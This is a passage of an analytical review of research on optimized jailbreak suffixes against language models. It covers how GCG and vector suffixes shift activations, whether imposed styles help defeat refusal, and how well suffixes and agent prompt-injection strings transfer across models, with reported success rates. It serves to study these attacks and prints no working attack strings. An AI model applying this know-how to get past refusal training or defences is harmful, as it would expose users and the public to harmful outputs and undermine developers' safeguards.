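In an invented example with four numbers per activation, the request alone gives (3, 1, −1, −3) and the suffix alone gives (1, −3, 3, −1). These two lists have a correlation of zero. Together, the request and suffix give (13, −9, 9, −13), which is three times the first list plus four times the second. This combined list has a correlation of 0.6 with the request and 0.8 with the suffix, so the suffix has somewhat more influence. The two correlations don't have to add up to 1.

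These are the results that the paper reports:

| Suffix | Correlation with the request alone | Correlation with the suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Verse (vectors) | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GCG suffixes, each fitted to one request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Numbered points (vectors) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Repetition (vectors) | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| BASIC program (vectors) | 0.17 | 0.83 |

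A GCG suffix outweighs the request, while the exclamation marks do not. This fits the finding in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that successful suffixes draw attention away from the request. But a correlation of 0.57 indicates that the request still has a good deal of influence with a GCG suffix. With the BASIC suffix, the request has very little influence on the first word, but the model still gave health tips when asked for them.

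The researchers tested the verse suffix on harmful requests, which Llama 2 nearly always refused. The correlation was 0.95, so the model was probably about to begin with the same words as usual. That would mean the suffix didn't make the model refuse in verse, at least not from the first word, and that refusal overrode the style. The paper doesn't describe how these refusals were written, though this would have been easy to check.

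The figure of 0.54 for the same suffix shows a weakness in the measure. If the activations for the request alone and the suffix alone were uncorrelated, the squares of the two correlations could add up to at most 1. For the verse suffix they add up to 0.90 + 0.29 = 1.19, so the two activations must already have been similar, and part of the 0.54 reflects that similarity rather than any influence of the suffix.

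Exclamation marks are also a very weak baseline. Random tokens of the same length would have better tested whether a suffix has to be found by search to have this effect, and a plain instruction such as "Answer in numbered points" would have shown how a suffix with an undisputed meaning scores. Without these comparisons, the correlations show only that successful suffixes strongly affect how an answer starts. Like a high dominance score, that is weak evidence about whether they carry a message.

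### Does the style make the model comply?

Even if a suffix clearly imposes a style, the style may be unrelated to why the model stops refusing. The suffix could change the style and prevent the refusal separately.

The rates on Llama 2 give some reason to think that a suffix's effect on refusal is separate from its effect on style. Among the suffixes fitted to harmful answers, the storytelling one produced its trait least often but had the highest success rate. It made the model tell a story in fewer than three in ten answers to harmless requests but defeated refusal more than nine times in ten. Unless stories were far more common in answers to harmful requests, most of the successful attacks didn't involve telling one. The token suffix for verse had a strong effect on style but none on refusal.

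Requests in plain words provide better evidence that style matters. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard test sets and removed the wording about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". They gave both versions to 36 models, and 32 complied more often with the original requests.

A stripped request is often just a noun phrase, so some of this difference may come from whether the text asks for something, rather than from its style. But Xiao and colleagues got the same effect in a separate experiment with styles they invented for it. They also looked at the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and found that wording associated with successful attacks was more common in the instructions those models were trained on. We would expect this if models had learned to associate certain styles with requests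 that deserve an answer.

Models can learn the association for other styles too. After Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests for poems, it complied more often with harmful requests for poems, and training on lists had the same effect for lists. So verse isn't inherently safe, and it may have failed against Llama 2 because that model had seen little verse in its chat training. Zhao and colleagues found that training models on harmless answers in certain styles could badly weaken their refusals, though verse weakened them much less than the other styles tested.

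In the plain-word experiment, however, asking for a style raised compliance less in the Llama and Gemma models than in other models, and in some cases lowered it. Yet the suffix for numbered points jailbroke Llama 2. If asking for a list in English has little effect on that model, the suffix probably does more than convey a request for a list. This comparison is loose because the test-set requests involved many styles and the results are for a whole family of models.

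Two easy experiments could test whether the style helps the suffixes defeat refusal. Researchers could add "Answer in numbered points" to the same 520 harmful requests and measure how often Llama 2 complies. They could also repeat the suffix search on harmful answers while penalizing bullet points. The style would be a side effect if the plain instruction failed and the search still found a suffix that worked just as well without the bullet points. If the instruction succeeded, or if suffixes stopped working once they lost the style, the style would be part of how they defeat refusal, and it would make sense to say that the model complies because of what the suffix conveys.

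## Whether an optimized string works on other models

Testing a suffix on a model that wasn't used to optimize it is another way to learn what the suffix contains. "Repeat the first sentence" has the same meaning for every model trained on English, so a suffix that works as an instruction should transfer to many models. A suffix built from hidden patterns in the training data should transfer to models trained on similar data, and less well to others. If a suffix exploits an accident of how one network stores its features, it should usually fail on a different network.

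The view that suffixes merely switch off refusal is consistent with a suffix working on other models or failing to, because each model could have its own weak spot, or models with similar safety training could share one unrelated to meaning. Failure to transfer is also hard to interpret, because a model may understand an instruction and still refuse to follow it.

### Text rather than token numbers

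A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. Developers use different vocabularies, so token 5,000 could be "Sure" in one model and a bracket in another, and "oppositeley" could be two tokens in one and four in the other.

Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes also worked on models that use completely different tokens for the same text. If the effect had depended on Vicuna's token numbers, or on the vectors it had learned for them, the suffixes should have failed on those models. The only input the models share is the text, so the text must contain something they can all use.

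An optimized string may work on another model without carrying a message. Common words and punctuation marks are single tokens in many vocabularies, so a second model may receive much the same tokens with different ID numbers. A row of brackets could therefore survive a change of tokenizer as well as a sentence could. A glitch token might not, because another tokenizer could split it into pieces that the search never tried.

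Prompts supplied as vectors instead of text transfer less well. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, point out that a prompt made of vectors won't fit a model whose vectors have a different length. When the lengths match, there is still no reason to expect the same vector to have the same effect in both models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) similarly found that attacks on the picture given to an image classifier could fool other classifiers, but attacks on a classifier's inner activations transferred little or not at all. So the vector suffix that made Llama 2 answer in BASIC probably wouldn't have that effect on another model.

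### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on 388 harmful requests to commercial models of the time. These are the shares of requests with which the models complied:

| Suffixes tried | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two optimized on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
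| One optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Several, counting a success with any | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row includes a long string made by joining three suffixes. The 86.6% for GPT-3.5 is therefore the success rate a persistent attacker could achieve, and no single suffix transferred that well. The PaLM-2 figures also reflect lenient scoring, since the researchers checked eight answers to each attempt and counted it as a success if any was harmful.

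The suffixes' success rates differed more than we would expect of clear instructions. Adding Guanaco, another open model, to the search produced a suffix that did slightly worse than the better Vicuna suffix on GPT-4 but worked on 37.6% of the requests to Claude 1, up from 2.6%. The long string did worse on GPT-4 than either, apparently because GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and responded with requests for clarification. We would expect this if GPT-4 processed the suffix as meaningful text, but it doesn't show that the shorter suffixes worked by being readable.

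Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain the high success rates on GPT models. This training made Vicuna in some sense a *distilled* copy, a model trained to imitate another. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Claude 2 had no such link to Vicuna, which may explain its lower rate, though what looked like a content filter in its chat interface may also have contributed.

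Zou and colleagues suggested testing this explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In a related experiment, they found that suffixes optimized on Llama models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a set of commercial models. The average doesn't show whether the gain was on Claude, as the explanation would predict. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports the explanation more directly. Training one model on only the harmless answers of another made jailbreaks transfer better between them. But that study covers jailbreaks in general, and two models with similar representations could respond the same way to a meaningless string as easily as to an instruction.

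Distillation also can't fully explain the transfer, since the suffixes worked on PaLM-2 and on several open models that the search didn't use. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal between language models that learn from similar sources.

Zou and colleagues also found that a search can go on for too long. In one run, success on the commercial models rose while the loss was falling steeply, then declined as the loss levelled off. The later changes still helped slightly on the models used in the search but made the suffix worse on the others, a sign of overfitting. A finished suffix may therefore combine something that many models respond to with adjustments that suit only a few. If readable words tended to appear before the peak and symbols replaced them afterwards, that would be good evidence that the words help a suffix transfer, but Zou and colleagues don't report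 what the suffix looked like at each stage.

### Less transfer than the early results suggested

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues (2024) found that optimized strings transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, much harder than models trained only on example answers.

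The resistance of preference-trained models is a problem for any claim that suffixes work on language models in general, but less of a problem for the instruction view. Preference training doesn't stop a model from reading English, so the resistance probably comes from what the model does with the suffix after reading it. The resistance also isn't absolute, since a suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had preference training, worked on 84% of new requests.

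Ball and colleagues studied which properties of a request or suffix correlate with transfer. Most of their data concerns transfer between requests on the same model. A suffix that carried content about the request it was optimized for should work better on similar requests, but similarity had little influence. When they measured similarity with each model's own representations, an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of success by 6% on Vicuna and 92% on Qwen 2.5, with the other two models in between. The odds rose by 4% to 25% when a separate program judged similarity.

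The push away from refusal had a much larger effect, and the request mattered too. When Ball and colleagues considered all their measures together, an increase of one standard deviation in the request's refusal score lowered the odds of success by about three quarters on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 and by over 99% on Vicuna, but had no clear effect on Llama 3.2.

The weak effect of similarity is evidence against suffixes carrying a topic, but not against a suffix carrying an instruction to repeat the first sentence, which would suit any request. The researchers didn't measure how readable the suffixes were, so their results can't show whether readable words help. Adding the number of English words in each suffix to the same analysis would be an easy way to find out.

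They tested transfer between different models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. In the first direction, a push one standard deviation stronger went with odds of success 3.8 times as high, and a larger sideways shift and a lower refusal score also helped. In the other direction, no property had a significant effect, probably because so few attacks succeeded. Even the clear result leaves the cause of transfer open, since we would still need to know why the same text pushes two networks away from refusal. (The link between attention and a suffix's success on many requests has the same limitation, because it comes from suffixes tested on the model they were made for.)

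### English words and word order

One proposed explanation for why an optimized string transfers between models is that they assign it the same meaning. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) compared GPT-2's representations of an optimized trigger with those of other texts. The trigger's representation was close to those of the racist sentences used as targets in the search, and to those of other racist sentences. The paper suggests that GPT-2 processes the trigger as meaningful text, even though it looks like nonsense to people. But the paper covers only this one old model and describes transfer as an open problem.

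In 2023, Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for differences between prompts that transferred well and prompts that didn't. They used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for completing facts, such as the city where Dante was born. They tested 41 types of fact on 15 older models without chat training. Prompts optimized on BERT-base gave 50.1% correct answers on that model, 32.3% on T5-large and 14.4% on the medium-sized GPT-2.

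The researchers then let BERT-base propose tokens and T5-large choose among them. Accuracy on BERT-base fell to 41.1%, but the average across all 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%. Real English words made up 86.0% of the words in the new prompts, compared with 81.7% for prompts from BERT-base alone and 99.4% for prompts written by people. The new prompts also seemed to depend less on word order, since they kept 28% of their accuracy on BERT-base after shuffling, compared with 23% for prompts from BERT-base alone.

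The link between English words and transfer suggests that readable content matters. The models all learned from English text in which a word like "born" has much the same use, whereas the effect of an odd fragment may depend on the details of one model. Zou and colleagues' impression that suffixes had more structure when the search used several models is consistent with this.

But the evidence is weak. Prompts optimized on BERT-base and GPT-2 together had the highest share of English words, 88.6%, yet transferred hardly better than those optimized on BERT-base alone. The evidence on word order is weaker still. Both sets of prompts gave 11.5% correct answers after shuffling, so the set that transferred better kept a larger share of its accuracy only because it started with lower accuracy. Prompts optimized on T5-large alone kept 36% of their accuracy and transferred poorly.

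Real words may also help a prompt transfer because of how tokenizers split text, which has little to do with meaning. The search can join word pieces into non-words such as "slalomgraphers", which another model's tokenizer may split differently. That tokenizer is more likely to keep a real word as a single unit. Rakotonirina and colleagues had also expected the prompts that transferred best to be closer in meaning to prompts written by people, but they found the opposite when they compared BERT-base alone with the BERT-base and T5-large combination. Closeness in meaning was instead associated with success on the model used in the search. They caution that none of the differences they found necessarily causes better transfer.

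There are further reasons to doubt that the finding extends to jailbreaks. A prompt for a fact has to specify which fact, while a jailbreak suffix can leave the content to the request it is attached to. The older models also were not trained to refuse requests. In a chat model, readable words could be a disadvantage, because safety training is more likely to cover a plain instruction to begin the answer with "Sure" than a garbled one.

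The "evil twins" are an intermediate case because they are harmless but come from a chat model. Melamed and colleagues tested 100 of them, optimized on Vicuna, on other open and commercial models. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 gave more than half of the answers its top rating for faithfulness to the original prompt. The optimization had started from GPT-4's readable guesses at the original prompts, which probably helped. Still, models can evidently extract content from gibberish optimized on another model, as they also did with the unnatural passages in question answering. Jailbreak suffixes may therefore transfer inconsistently more because models differ in how they refuse than because they differ in what they can read.

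### Models of 2025 and 2026

Later tests on older models found lower transfer rates than the 2023 tests did. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes transferred to GPT-4 in 17% of cases, to GPT-3.5 in 15.5% and to Phi-2 in 7.5%. Both GPT rates are higher than the 9% it found on Llama 2. The paper takes this as a sign that different models share weaknesses, but Llama 2 may just be harder to attack.

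For newer models, some of the clearest evidence comes from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads while doing a task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on seven other models. The strings succeeded roughly a quarter to a third of the time on most models of the same family, and somewhat less often on a large model in that family that reasons at length before answering. They mostly failed on other families, where the highest success rate was 7.7%, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

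This pattern is easier to explain if the strings rely on features that related models share than if they contain a readable instruction, since the other families read English too. But those families may have been better trained to resist injected instructions. The rates may also differ for jailbreaks, because these strings didn't have to overcome a refusal of a harmful request.

Small changes to a model can be enough to stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) tested models with and without a defense that adds a small set of trained weights. Suffixes optimized on the original models never worked on the defended versions, and almost none transferred in the other direction. The defended models presumably still understood the same English, so a suffix must rely on more than a model's vocabulary and general knowledge of language. But the defense is meant to change how the search for a suffix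 behaves, so ordinary retraining might have less effect.

Such strings still affect some recent models. *SALSA* (2026) reports high success on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including some from families that the search hadn't used, and concludes that newer safety training does not by itself defeat the attack. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026. Results on open models poorly predict results on commercial ones, because a company can also screen its model's inputs and outputs.
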